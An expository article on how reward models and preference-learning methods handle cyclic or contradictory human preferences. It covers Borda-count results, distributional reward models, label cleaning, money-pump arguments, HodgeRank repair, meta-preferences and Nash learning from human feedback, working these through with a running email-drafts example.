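Sources disagree about how far the Borda result extends. *Aggregation* warns that it can fail when evaluators' preferences are intransitive. The proof that Halpern and colleagues give doesn't need transitivity, and it correctly orders the three drafts by their 110, 100 and 90 wins. But it does require the two options in each comparison to be drawn independently from the same pool. Asking about one pair ten times as often violates this condition. The proof also assumes that each answer's score can be adjusted separately, whereas real reward models calculate scores from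 shared features, so changing one answer's score changes others. Halpern and colleagues report a theorem by Ge and colleagues that training simple models of this kind can score one answer above another that every evaluator prefers. Compromising over contradictory pairs can therefore make a model misrank a pair on which everyone agrees.

The worst case also depends on how the developer samples the pairs. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) compares the average satisfaction a trained chatbot provides with the best achievable average when users have different preferences. Under some ways of sampling pairs, there is no limit to how many times higher the best average could be.

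### Learning a distribution of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose to fix this by having the reward model output a range of possible scores for each answer. One version gives a mean and a variance, and the other assigns a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores. Training adjusts these distributions so that, when a score is drawn at random for each of two answers, the one the evaluator chose gets the higher score as often as possible. The long and short answers would both get wide distributions, since their value changes from day to day. Collecting more comparisons wouldn't remove this spread, because it doesn't come from having too little data.

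One test of this idea used a public Anthropic dataset in which evaluators judged half of the comparisons by how helpful the answers were and the other half by how harmless they were. The reward model's input didn't include which standard applied. The mean-and-variance version attributed 11% of the variation in scores to hidden context when trained on the helpfulness half, 23% when trained on the harmlessness half, and 47% when trained on both. The higher figure for the combined data shows that this version could detect missing context, although it couldn't identify what was missing.

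The researchers then checked how often each reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on "jailbreak" prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. They also measured how often each model's scores matched evaluators' judgments of which answer to a harmless prompt was more helpful.

| Reward model, trained on both halves | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees about helpfulness |
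| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, judged by the average | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, judged cautiously | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Several scores, judged by the average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Several scores, judged cautiously | 13.4% | 66.2% |

"Cautiously" means ranking each answer by the score in its distribution that it has only a 1% chance of falling below. Using the distributions without this caution made results slightly worse, so the improvement came from the caution. Caution makes sense when one of the hidden standards is about avoiding harm. It is less obviously right for the evaluator with short days and long days, who may prefer an answer she usually loves to one she never minds. The distribution shows that her judgments conflict, but someone still has to decide how to handle the conflict.

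A range of scores can also represent some cycles. For example, three dice can be numbered 2, 4, 9; 1, 6, 8; and 3, 5, 7, with each number on two faces. The first die beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with probability 5/9. The version with several scores can reproduce this pattern. The mean-and-variance version can't, because the answer with the higher mean always wins more often than not. Any cycle disappears once training ranks answers by a single number, whether an average or a cautious score.

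### Near-duplicate answers

The rambling answer changed the winner because it was a worse copy of the long one, but a copy of equal quality can also change the winner. Suppose somebody adds C′ to the three email drafts. It is identical to C except for a synonym, so the evaluator treats it exactly like C and picks between C and C′ at random. The average win rates become 50% for A, 57% for B and 47% for each version of C. B overtakes A because it does well against C and is now compared with two versions of it.

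Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that standard reward-model training has this weakness in general. The weakness matters because chatbots write most of the answers that evaluators compare, and chatbots tend to paraphrase the same few ideas many times. The reward model then depends partly on how often the chatbot happened to repeat each idea.

Procaccia and colleagues solve this by weighting each answer by how unusual it is. They place all possible answers in a space where similar texts lie close together, and an answer's weight is the share of the space that lies nearer to it than to any other answer in the data. If C′ is added next to C, the two split C's old share. With a third of the weight each for A and B, and a sixth each for C and C′, the original order A, B, C returns. They prove that adding a close enough copy changes the scores by an arbitrarily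 small amount, provided evaluators value similar answers similarly.

Procaccia and colleagues illustrated the problem with descriptions of Paris. A language model wrote the descriptions and simulated evaluators who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Under standard training, descriptions focused on romance scored highest. After the researchers added near-duplicates to the data, descriptions focused on art scored highest. The weighted method gave roughly the same scores both times. The researchers designed this case to show the effect and say it is not evidence of how common the problem is. The method also needs a measure of similarity, and a poor one could treat "take the pills with food" and "take the pills without food" as near-duplicates.

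### Cleaning the labels

Developers often deal with contradictory labels before training. The simplest method is to collect several judgments of each pair and keep only the majority verdict. Halpern and colleagues note that this replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many rivals they beat by majority. The three drafts tie under this rule because each beats one rival and loses to the other. The reward model therefore gives them equal scores, as it would for somebody who doesn't care which draft she gets.

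More elaborate cleaning can greatly improve reward models. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) started with 40 million comparisons from public sources and kept 26 million. People first checked a small set carefully. Language models then labelled more pairs, guided by similar human-checked examples, and the researchers looked for further pairs resembling those that their current reward model got wrong. For most of the data, they accepted a label if it matched the current reward model's ranking, and otherwise used the language models to judge the pair. They also filtered the data with a second reward model, trained only on human-checked labels.

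The project's best model with eight billion parameters averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which was almost nine times larger. Adding pairs from the 14 million rejects to the training data, with the winner and loser swapped, raised the average to 88.6. In an earlier version of the project, adding 12 million uncleaned comparisons did not improve on the small starting set.

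The human checks contributed most. In one round of cleaning, filtering by language models alone added 0.1 points, while filtering by people added 2.3. In a separate test, checks by people who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved the model by 0.4 points, while checks by people who also had search engines, other AI tools and detailed guidelines improved it by 3.2. Much of the benefit therefore probably came from correcting plain errors, such as a vote for code that doesn't run. Benchmark scores are well suited to showing this kind of gain, since most of the questions have one answer marked as correct.

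Another approach leaves the labels alone and changes the training formula to expect some wrong ones. If the evaluator really prefers the first answer with probability p, and something flips her label with probability ε, then

probability of the recorded label = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p).

Training fits p through this formula, so it can recover a strong preference from diluted data. Earlier methods used one value of ε for the whole dataset. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) estimate ε for each pair from the length of the answers, how predictable their text is, and how far apart the model already scores them. A pair with an ε of 0.5 has no influence on training, and above 0.5 the method can treat the label as reversed. They cite an earlier finding that raising the share of flipped labels by 10% can reduce a chatbot's performance by 30%. Wu saw only a small drop in reward-model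 accuracy after swapping 10% of labels, but the two figures measure different things, and a small loss of accuracy in the reward model can accompany a larger loss of performance in the chatbot.

This approach assumes that the evaluator's real intentions follow the Bradley–Terry model and that flips come from outside, through distraction or tampering. A single error rate below 50% can weaken a preference but never reverse it, so only separate rates for each pair can turn a consistent ranking into a cycle. For the three drafts, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that she would choose A over C 84% of the time, but the recorded figure is 40%. Explaining the difference requires an error rate ε of 0.645 for that pair, which would mean that she gave the wrong answer about A and C almost two times in three.

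### What does filtering discard?

If the contradiction is real, filtering can remove the evidence for it. Dropping every one of her 300 comparisons that disagrees with the first ranking, A, B, C, removes 30 choices of B over A, 30 of C over B, and 60 of C over A. The remaining 180 comparisons are unanimous. If the developer had started with the ranking C, B, A, the same procedure would have removed those 180 and left the other 120, which are unanimous in the opposite direction. Skywork-Reward-V2 guards against this by getting a second opinion on comparisons that disagree with the current model, instead of deleting them immediately. But the second opinion is only a judgment of which answer is better, so it can't show that she wants both.

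In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied what developers lose by treating disagreement as noise. They examined two datasets in which several evaluators had judged each pair of answers. Evaluators preferred different answers in 39% of pairs in the first dataset and 24% in the second, HelpSteer2. In samples of these pairs, more than three-quarters of the disagreements involved matters such as length, format, or a request that could mean two things. For example, evaluators split between a 356-word answer and a 53-word answer about whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. Errors in the answers contributed to the disagreement in 14% of cases in one dataset and 24% in the other. The public release of HelpSteer2 had left out the pairs with high disagreement.

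These are disagreements between people, so the proportions may not hold for one person's contradictory choices. Ghafouri and colleagues looked at repeated scores from the same people and judged that most of the contradictions came from people having no real view. Filtering those out loses little. But someone with no view and someone with a divided view can leave the same record of two choices for A and two for B.

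Standard reward models don't help identify which pairs of answers people disagree about. Zhang and colleagues found that these models scored one answer well above the other whether or not evaluators had agreed, even when the training data included every individual judgment. When the smaller gap in scores was used to tell a divided pair from an agreed one, standard models were right 44% to 49% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Models that learned a distribution of scores did better, but the best was right only about 65% of the time.

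## Should contradictory preferences be made consistent, and how?

A standard reward model turns the evaluator's contradictory choices among three email drafts into a ranking, but that ranking depends on which pairs the developer asked about most. The developer could instead make the evaluator's preferences consistent by choosing which ones to discard. That makes sense only if her cyclic preferences are a mistake, and philosophers disagree about whether they are.

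### The money pump

The best-known argument that cyclic preferences are mistakes is the *money pump*, in which a trader takes money from someone with such preferences and leaves her with the option she started with. Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) opens with an example set in 1955. A university has offered a candidate contract A, a full professorship at $5,000. The dean also has contract B, an associate professorship at $5,500, and contract C, an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because each step up in rank is worth more to her than $500. But she prefers C to A, because $1,000 is a lot of money. For $20, the dean swaps her A for C. For another $20 he swaps C for B, and for a third $20 he swaps B for A. She has her original contract back but is $60 poorer, and the dean can repeat the swaps.

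The obvious reply is that she can avoid the money pump by planning ahead. Suppose she knows all the offers in advance and works backwards from the last one. If she holds B, she will pay to get A back. So when she holds C, her real choice is between keeping C and ending up with A minus the fees, and she prefers C. She therefore makes the first trade and refuses the second. A forum post, *a confusion about preference orderings*, argues that the money pump works only on people who can't plan. Such people would do badly even with consistent preferences, because they would never accept a small loss now for a larger gain later.

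Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, answer this with a pump that works on people who do plan. The candidate starts with A and knows that the dean will make up to three offers:

| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Pay $20 to keep A | She has A, minus $20 | The dean makes offer 2 |
| 2. Swap A for B | She has B | The dean makes offer 3 |
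| 3. Swap A for C | She has C | She keeps A for free |

At the third offer she would take C, which she prefers to A. She would therefore accept the second offer, because refusing it means getting C and she would rather have B. Refusing the first offer then means getting B, and she prefers A even after paying $20 for it, so she pays to keep a contract she already had. If she would always pay one cent more for the next contract in the cycle, a longer series of offers can extract over a million dollars from her in the same way.

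An earlier money pump for people who plan ahead was weak because it required them to trust their future judgment even at points they could reach only by choosing irrationally, when they would have good reason to doubt it. In this version, the choice that planning recommends always ends the negotiation, so they need to trust their future judgment only as long as they haven't yet made a mistake.

Her payment is sensible because it protects her from choices she would otherwise make later. The drinker is glad of the host's one-glass limit for the same reason. Gustafsson accepts this but faults the preferences that make the protection necessary. He also thinks it doesn't matter whether anyone ever meets such a dean, because his argument is about what is rational, not what is useful.

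An AI deciding whether to overrule someone's preferences has more reason to care about actual losses. Such losses may be rare. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites an argument by Laibson and Yariv that competition drives money-pumping traders out of the market. But some people do lose money this way. *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences*, an essay on repairing preferences, gives the example of a gambling addict who otherwise cares about money but whose cyclic preferences lead to predictable losses at the casino. Even then, the money pump shows only that something in the cycle has to change. It works equally well from any starting point in the cycle, so it gives no reason to drop any particular preference.

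### Options described too coarsely

Some apparent mistakes disappear when the options are described properly. Amartya Sen gives the example of a guest who always takes the second-largest slice of cake. Offered a small slice and a medium one, he takes the small one, but if there is also a large slice, he takes the medium one. Adding a slice he doesn't take changes his choice between the other two, which violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Neumann (2007) argues in *Choosing and Describing* that such examples show a violation only because the descriptions leave out something that matters to the person choosing. This guest wants as much cake as he can have without taking the biggest slice, so his choices are consistent once the description of each option includes the other slices available.

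A defender of cycles can use the same move against the money pump. The candidate may think it worse to have paid $20 for a contract she could have kept for free than simply to have the contract and $20 less. She could then prefer B to the worse outcome and refuse the dean's first offer. Gustafsson replies that if any difference between outcomes counts, no series of choices could ever be irrational. He proposes treating two outcomes as different only if it is rational to care about the difference. Politeness is presumably a good reason to care whether a slice is the largest, but he argues that the mere fact that she could have kept the contract for free is not a good reason to distinguish the outcomes.

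A learner can also describe the options too finely. If an AI treats every slice offered to a dinner guest on every occasion as a unique option, it will never find a contradiction in the guest's choices, but it won't learn anything that applies to the next dinner either. Somebody has to tell it which differences the guest could reasonably care about, which is another of the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann found unavoidable.

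### Can a cycle be reasonable?

In *Choosing Well* (2023), the philosopher Chrisoula Andreou defends people with cyclic preferences. One of her main examples is Warren Quinn's "self-torturer", who wears a pain-causing device and is paid each time he turns it up one setting. Each step adds so little pain that he always prefers the next setting to the current one. But he prefers the first setting, with no pain and no money, to the last, where he is rich and in agony.

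Andreou thinks that the self-torturer's preferences may be perfectly reasonable and that his mistake would be to act on every one of them. People compare options with each other, but they also judge each option as good, poor or terrible. Andreou argues that a series of choices should never leave someone in a worse category than one they could have reached. The self-torturer should therefore stop somewhere in the good range, even though he would prefer the next setting.

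Thoma (2024), in *Preferences: What We Can and Can't Do with Them*, gets a similar result without the categories. She applies the *uncovered-choice rule* to the whole series. Option X covers option Y if the person prefers X to Y and to everything that Y is preferred to. The rule forbids ending up with a covered option. In the dean's office, A covers "A minus $20", because the candidate prefers A to "A minus $20" and prefers both to B. She may end up with A, B or C, but she may not pay to keep A. The rule stops the dean from exploiting her cycle but leaves the cycle intact, which suggests that an AI might be able to act on a cycle without repairing it.

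To follow this rule, the candidate must at some point refuse an offer that she prefers to the alternative. Gustafsson rejects this because he thinks a choice should depend only on what is still possible, not on past offers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think recent work strongly challenges this assumption. That work shows that people with incomplete preferences can escape money pumps by never accepting anything worse than an option they turned down earlier. If it is reasonable to take past offers into account like this, the money pump doesn't prove that cycles are irrational.

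Other philosophers have asked whether preference has to be transitive. Donald Davidson compared preference to length, arguing that if "longer than" were not transitive, it would make no sense to measure length with a number. Veit describes a reply by the economist Paul Anand, who compares preference to sport instead. A low-ranked team may have the right players to beat the champions, and nobody concludes the results are a mistake. Veit thinks there is no single correct theory of rationality to settle the matter, and that whether to assume transitivity depends on what a model is for.

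José Luis Bermúdez argues that it can be rational for a person's preference between two options to reverse when the options are described differently, even if the person knows they are the same options. His example is Macbeth, who prefers fulfilling his duty to King Duncan over murdering him, but also prefers bravely taking the throne over backing away from his resolution. Both comparisons are between sparing Duncan and killing him. Bermúdez calls such preferences *quasi-cyclical* and defends them on the grounds that each description draws attention to real reasons that the other obscures.

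Dohrn (2024), in *Can quasi-cyclical preferences be rational?*, objects that a preference is supposed to guide action. If Macbeth knowingly and deliberately kills Duncan, then he prefers to kill him, and his loyalty is only a wish that was outweighed. Bermúdez takes Macbeth's later remorse as a sign that he still has both preferences. Dohrn answers that Macbeth may simply have changed his mind, or may have had conflicting wishes all along.

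Whether contradictory attitudes count as preferences or as wishes may matter less than it seems for an AI learning from evaluators. Suppose an evaluator prefers draft A when she thinks of it as the honest reply and draft C when she thinks of it as the kind one. Either way, she has reasons for both choices, and a method that keeps one comparison and discards the other as noise will lose some of those reasons.

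### Changing as little as possible

If a developer decides to repair a cycle, the most natural approach is to change as few preferences as possible. In *Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones*, the blogger niplav represents each preference as an arrow between two options. A simple program then tries every possible ranking and counts how many arrows it would have to add or remove to produce each one. *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* is a later, much longer version of the same project.

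The three email drafts have six possible rankings. The evaluator usually chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. Three of the rankings reverse just one of these preferences, and the other three reverse two:

| Ranking | Preference reversed | How often she chose that way | Choices contradicted, out of 300 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, B, C | C over A | 60% | 120 |
| B, C, A | A over B | 70% | 140 |
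| C, A, B | B over C | 70% | 140 |

Suppose a person tends to choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Three rankings each contradict only one of these preferences, so counting preferences leaves a three-way tie. A developer can break the tie by dropping the weakest preference, C over A. The resulting ranking, A, B, C, contradicts fewer of the person's choices than any other.

Ties become more common as the number of options grows. In niplav's example with seven options, 49 rankings are equally close to the original preferences. The later essay checks all 33.6 million patterns of preference among five options, including patterns with missing preferences. Fewer than 10% have a single best repair, and the average number of equally good repairs is 9.4. In a random sample of patterns with seven options, the average is 36.

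Finding the best repair is also slow. An exhaustive search over 20 options would have to check about 2.4 billion billion rankings. Cleverer methods help, but the essay proves that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method can solve every case quickly as the number of options grows.

A minimal repair can also damage preferences that were already consistent. Someone may rank fruits consistently and dairy products consistently, but be inconsistent about food in general. The essay gives examples in which every minimal repair reverses the ranking within a consistent group like the fruits. It does prove a weaker guarantee. If the person prefers everything in one group to everything in another, and the two groups together include all the options, a minimal repair will still rank the first group above the second.

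A more basic objection is that a weak preference isn't necessarily mistaken. Like the Boltzmann model, minimal editing treats what someone does most reliably as what she wants. If a cycle included both the dieter's habit of eating cake at parties and her weaker resolution to eat less of it, minimal editing would keep the habit and discard the resolution.

### Separating the ranking from the cycle

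*Hodge decomposition* splits the strength of every preference into a part that fits a ranking and a part that forms cycles, so there is no need to choose which preference to reverse. The essay uses a version called HodgeRank, which Jiang and colleagues developed for combining people's ratings.

The calculation for the three drafts takes only a few steps. First, measure each preference by how far it is from an even split. She chooses A over B 70% of the time, so that margin is 0.20. The margin for B over C is also 0.20, and the margin for C over A is 0.10. In a perfect ranking, the margins would cancel out around the circle, because whatever someone gains by going from C up to B and from B up to A, she loses by going from A back down to C. Here they add up to 0.50. Dividing this equally among the three pairs gives a circular part of about 0.17 for each pair, and whatever is left over belongs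 to the ranking:

| Preference | Margin | Ranking part | Circular part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A over B | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| B over C | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| C over A | 0.10 | −0.07 | 0.17 |

The ranking part corresponds to scores of about 0.03 for A, 0 for B and −0.03 for C, the scores whose differences best fit her margins by least squares. The ranking is A, B, C again, but it explains very little of her behavior, since the circular part accounts for about 93% of the sum of her squared margins. For comparison, someone who chose A over B and B over C at the same rates but followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly would have a circular part of only about 0.02 per pair.

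When every pair has been compared, HodgeRank gives the same ranking as the Borda count, and so the same ranking as a standard reward model trained on equal numbers of comparisons. Its advantage is that it also measures how much the ranking leaves out. A developer who saw that 93% of an evaluator's preferences were circular would have a good reason not to optimise for the other 7%. The essay also gives every pair the same weight, so asking about A and C ten times as often would not reverse the ranking if the evaluator's choice rates stayed the same.

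HodgeRank is also much faster than minimal editing because it only requires solving an ordinary least-squares problem, which a computer can do quickly even with many options. It still works when some comparisons are missing. Its answer is unique as long as ties are acceptable. For example, if the evaluator had also chosen C over A 70% of the time, all three drafts would have had the same score.

However, HodgeRank shares some of the weaknesses of minimal editing. It left every consistent group in order in 87.5% of all patterns with five options, but in only about a third of random patterns with ten. The essay proves that if a method always preserves each such group in at least one of its answers, it must sometimes return an enormous number of answers.

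We can't tell from the circular part, or from the choice rates, whether the evaluator's ranking changes from day to day or she feels torn every time. If her ranking changes, the right response might be to find out what kind of day it is, but there may be nothing to find out if she feels torn every time.

### When the options are gambles

Most real decisions have uncertain results, and people's preferences about risk can be inconsistent even when they have no trouble ranking the possible results. The standard example is the Allais paradox:

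| Choice | Safer option | Riskier option |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | $1 million for certain | 89% chance of $1 million, 10% chance of $5 million, 1% chance of nothing |
| Second | 11% chance of $1 million | 10% chance of $5 million |

Many people pick the safer option in the first choice and the riskier one in the second. But both choices involve the same trade-off. In the first, both options include an 89% chance of $1 million, and in the second, both include an 89% chance of nothing. Without this shared part, each choice is between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. Standard decision theory requires people to ignore the shared part, a condition known as *independence*. If someone doesn't ignore it, no utility function fits their preferences.

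The repair essay could not satisfactorily extend its methods to such cases. Arrows between outcomes, even with a strength attached to each, can't represent the Allais pattern, because everyone involved prefers $5 million to $1 million. Arrows between gambles can represent it, but there are infinitely many gambles even with two outcomes, and some patterns of preference among them have no finite description. The essay found no method for repairing preferences in this general form. HodgeRank is fast because it works on a short list of options with no uncertainty, which excludes many of the decisions people would most want an AI's help with.

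### Letting the person decide what counts as a bias

These methods use only the pattern of the preferences. In *Learning (meta-)preferences*, Armstrong proposes also using what people think about their preferences. People procrastinate and wish they didn't, and some have prejudices they would rather not have. Such wishes are *meta-preferences*, and Armstrong would have the AI learn them together with ordinary preferences.

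One proposal starts with the preferences a person reveals in her behaviour and corrects them for bias. Her meta-preferences determine the correction. She may not want certain factors, such as prejudice or worry, to influence her. She may also want her decisions to meet standards that they don't, such as sticking to a plan. Something counts as a bias only if she regards it as one at some level. Under this rule, an AI couldn't dismiss someone's love of cake as a mistake just because cake is unhealthy, but it could if she wished she were less tempted.

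Higher levels take priority over lower ones. Someone might want to procrastinate less but not want this wish to make her less imaginative, and the second concern would limit the first. The guest with the cake shows why the extra level is useful. Most people would agree that an option they don't choose shouldn't affect their decision, but also that taking the second-largest slice is a fair exception. An AI that knew only the general rule would treat the guest's politeness as an error and try to correct it.

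Meta-preferences could resolve some cycles that the other methods can't. Suppose the evaluator chooses draft C over draft A mainly because C is shorter, but she doesn't want length to affect her judgment. The AI then has a reason to discard her preference for C over A, regardless of how often she chose C. But if she says only that she wants to be consistent, the AI learns that one of the three preferences should be discarded, but not which one.

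The proposal becomes circular because the AI can't observe meta-preferences and has to infer them from what the person does and says. Armstrong assumes that people know their meta-preferences only imperfectly. The AI therefore needs a model of the errors in people's statements about their errors, which is the same problem one level up. Adding another level of preferences would help only if the AI knew how to infer the preferences at that level. Armstrong stops after three levels of meta-preference, partly because he isn't sure that a longer series would converge.

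An AI could also choose its questions to get a particular result. Armstrong suggests using only evidence that the AI couldn't have affected, such as the person's behaviour over the past year. But many people will not have expressed a view on most of their biases in that time. The AI would then have to work out what they would have said if someone had asked, which again depends on the question. He concludes that the AI should be conservative and stay close to the meta-preferences that people feel most strongly about. This makes the method safer but leaves many conflicts unresolved.

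### Is there a consistent self underneath?

Economists face the same problem when they advise governments on policies that are supposed to make people better off by their own standards. If people's choices are inconsistent, the economist has to decide which choices reflect those standards. Thoma describes the usual approach, *preference purification*, as an attempt to find the preferences that a person ought to have had by her own standards. It always involves treating some of her actual preferences as mistakes.

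In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2009) try to do without a theory of what people really want. They say someone unambiguously chooses x over y if she never picks y when x is available, no matter how the options are presented. These unambiguous choices can't form a cycle. If she unambiguously chose A over B, B over C, and C over A, she could never pick any of them when choosing among the three, but she has to pick one.

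The drawback is that the relation often leaves options unranked. The evaluator sometimes picks each of the three email drafts over each of the others, so Bernheim and Rangel's method doesn't rank them. If there were a fourth draft that she never picked because it was addressed to the wrong person, the method would rank it below the other three. An AI that followed this approach would avoid clear errors and otherwise stay neutral.

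To get more answers, Bernheim and Rangel allow the economist to disregard some choices when there is evidence that the person misunderstood her options. Their example is American visitors to Britain who look left before stepping into the road and get hit by cars coming from the right. Stepping out is not evidence that they wanted to be hit, because they were wrong about where the traffic was coming from. The dieter knows she is choosing cake, so disregarding her choices at parties would need some other justification.

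Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object to the idea of purification. They argue that it treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, whose true preferences would appear if the shell were removed, and that psychology gives no reason to believe in this inner agent. Their example is a cafeteria customer who picks cake or fruit depending on which is displayed more prominently. Even if he had unlimited attention, intelligence and self-control, his desire for cake could still depend on how it looked on the counter, and he would not have made any error of reasoning. Removing his limitations might therefore leave his preferences as inconsistent as before.

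Thoma is more optimistic that people have underlying attitudes against which their preferences can be checked. She thinks people usually start with attitudes to particular features of an option, such as its price or how painful it is, and build an overall preference from these. The overall preference can misrepresent those attitudes, in which case it is mistaken by the person's own standards. But even if Thoma is right, clear attitudes to each feature don't guarantee a consistent ranking. The shopper with the Christmas ornaments knows exactly what she thinks of every ball in every box, yet her preferences among the boxes form a cycle. If there is no further fact about how she weighs the colours against each other, making her preferences consistent gives her a new ranking rather than revealing one she already had.

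### Values instead of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that preferences are the wrong target for an AI. Like Slovic, they think people construct their preferences, and they divide this process into three stages. A person first evaluates the options by several standards, such as honesty and kindness. She then weighs these standards against each other as far as she can, and how she weighs them depends on the situation. Finally, she acts on the result, which may leave some options unranked. For example, she may not rank a democratic country where she risks severe poverty above or below a wealthier one where she would have no political freedom.

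Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a contradiction between two choices may mean only that a person weighed their values differently on two occasions. Making the choices consistent would then hide the values that explain them. They suggest learning the values themselves, perhaps with help from language models, which have learned much about how people use words like "helpful" and "honest". They accept reward models for narrow tasks such as planning a trip or buying groceries, where people are usually willing to trade one consideration against another, but they object to an assistant that applies a single set of rewards to every part of someone's life.

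Another proposal is to align an AI assistant with the standards that people would agree a good assistant should meet. When two options are hard to compare, such an assistant would help the person make an informed choice instead of declaring one option better. It would also respect the person's values, even when they conflicted with an immediate request. Its proponents point out that developers already do something like this. Evaluators who compare chatbot answers usually judge how well each one meets a standard such as helpfulness or harmlessness, not which one they would personally like to receive.

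This proposal removes the need to repair many contradictions, because an assistant that leaves a hard choice to the person doesn't need to rank the options for her. But the assistant still has to learn what good assistance is from people's judgments, and those can be inconsistent too, as many of the harmfulness scores in PluriHarms were. It also can't leave every choice to the person. When it drafts an email reply for her, it has to choose what to write before she can review it, and if she wants the reply to be both honest and kind, the standards of good assistance may not determine which reply to write.

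## Can an AI act on cyclic preferences without a ranking?

An assistant writing an email reply must pick a draft even if the evaluator's preferences among the drafts form a cycle. It can do so without inventing a ranking by looking for a way of choosing that no alternative reliably beats, instead of looking for the best draft.

### Two proposers

Paul Christiano describes a method of this kind in Arbital's *Optimizing with comparisons*. He finds it much easier to say which of two actions is better than to rate one action on its own, because the right score depends on the system's other options. So he proposes a game in which two players each suggest an action, an evaluator compares them, and the player whose action she prefers gains what the other loses.

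If her preferences fit a ranking, both players end up proposing the top option. If her preferences form a cycle, neither player can settle on one option, because the other would switch to whatever beats it. Both players then have to choose at random, with some probability for each option. The solution is an *equilibrium*, where neither player can do better by changing only their own probabilities. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that such games have one.

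If the equilibrium sometimes chooses option x, then for any other option y, there is some option against which x does better than y, unless x and y do equally well against every option. Christiano says this is basically enough to make him happy with an AI's behaviour. He calls the equilibrium "the only possibly-sensible solution" when preferences come as comparisons, though he adds that this doesn't make it sensible.

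The equilibrium also fits the uncovered-choice rule that Thoma applied to the candidate in the dean's office, at least if each comparison counts only as a win or a loss. An AI playing the game for the candidate would choose contracts A, B and C each a third of the time. It would never choose "A minus $20", because A does at least as well against every option and better against some.

### Solving the game for the three drafts

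The evaluator chooses A over B 70% of the time, B over C 70% and C over A 60%. At the equilibrium, the assistant writes A 40% of the time, B 20% and C 40%. To check this, suppose a rival always proposes the same draft, and count a draft as winning half of its comparisons with itself:

| Rival's draft | Wins when the assistant writes A (40%) | Wins when it writes B (20%) | Wins when it writes C (40%) | Total |
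| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.4 × 50% = 20% | 0.2 × 70% = 14% | 0.4 × 40% = 16% | 50% |
| B | 0.4 × 30% = 12% | 0.2 × 50% = 10% | 0.4 × 70% = 28% | 50% |
| C | 0.4 × 60% = 24% | 0.2 × 30% = 6% | 0.4 × 50% = 20% | 50% |

No single draft beats the mixture more than half the time. A rival who randomises among drafts can't do better, because their win rate is an average of the individual drafts' win rates.

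In a cycle of three, each draft's share is proportional to the margin between the other two. The margins are again 20 points for A over B, 20 for B over C and 10 for C over A, so A gets 20/50, B gets 10/50 and C gets 20/50.

These shares depend only on her choice rates. Asking about A and C ten times as often reversed the ranking from a standard reward model, but it doesn't change the shares. Adding a near-copy of C doesn't change the shares of A or B, since the two copies divide C's 40% between them. If one option beats each of the others more than half the time, its equilibrium share is 100%, so the evaluator who usually wants short answers would get a short answer whether or not a rambling one was among the options.

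But under the equilibrium, the assistant can write a draft less often when she likes it more. If she chose A over B 90% of the time instead of 70%, the shares would become 29% for A, 14% for B and 57% for C. A's share would fall because A would be a stronger proposal for the rival, and C is the only draft that beats it. A small change in her preferences can also shift the shares sharply. If she chooses C over A 51% of the time, the assistant writes C in 49% of cases. If she chooses C over A 49% of the time, A beats both of the others and the assistant never writes C. A sample of 100 comparisons is too small to distinguish these two cases reliably.

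Voting theorists found the same solution decades ago. A *maximal lottery*, which the mathematician Peter Fishburn studied in 1984, is a lottery over candidates that on average does at least as well as any other lottery in a head-to-head vote. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) cites a proof by Brandl and Brandt that maximal lotteries are the only rule of their kind to satisfy the conditions in Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, which no rule that returns a single ranking can meet. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) and *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) both match standard RLHF to the Borda count and training by this game to maximal lotteries.

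### Training a chatbot to play

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, turned the game into a way of training language models. They replace the reward model with a *preference model*, which reads two answers and estimates how likely a person is to prefer the first. Training then looks for

max over π, min over π′ of P(π beats π′),

where π is the chatbot's policy, meaning the probability with which it gives each answer, and π′ is any rival policy. In practice, both players also pay a penalty for drifting from the original model.

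This seems to require training two chatbots against each other, which is expensive and unstable. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, proved that one is enough. The game is the same from both sides, so a chatbot can play against itself. It writes several answers, the preference model compares them, and each answer's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. In its simplest form, the update is

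new probability of y ∝ old probability of y × exp(η × win rate of y against the chatbot's current answers),

where η sets the size of the step.

If the assistant starts by writing the three drafts equally often, their win rates are 53% for A, 50% for B and 47% for C, so A becomes more common. That helps C, which beats A. As C spreads, B does better, which in turn helps A. The shares circle around 40%, 20% and 40% without settling there. Swamy and colleagues therefore prove their result for the average over all rounds of training. Keeping every past version of a large language model would take too much memory, so Munos and colleagues compare each answer with answers from a blend of the current chatbot and the original one. They prove that the latest version then converges to the equilibrium of the game with the penalty.

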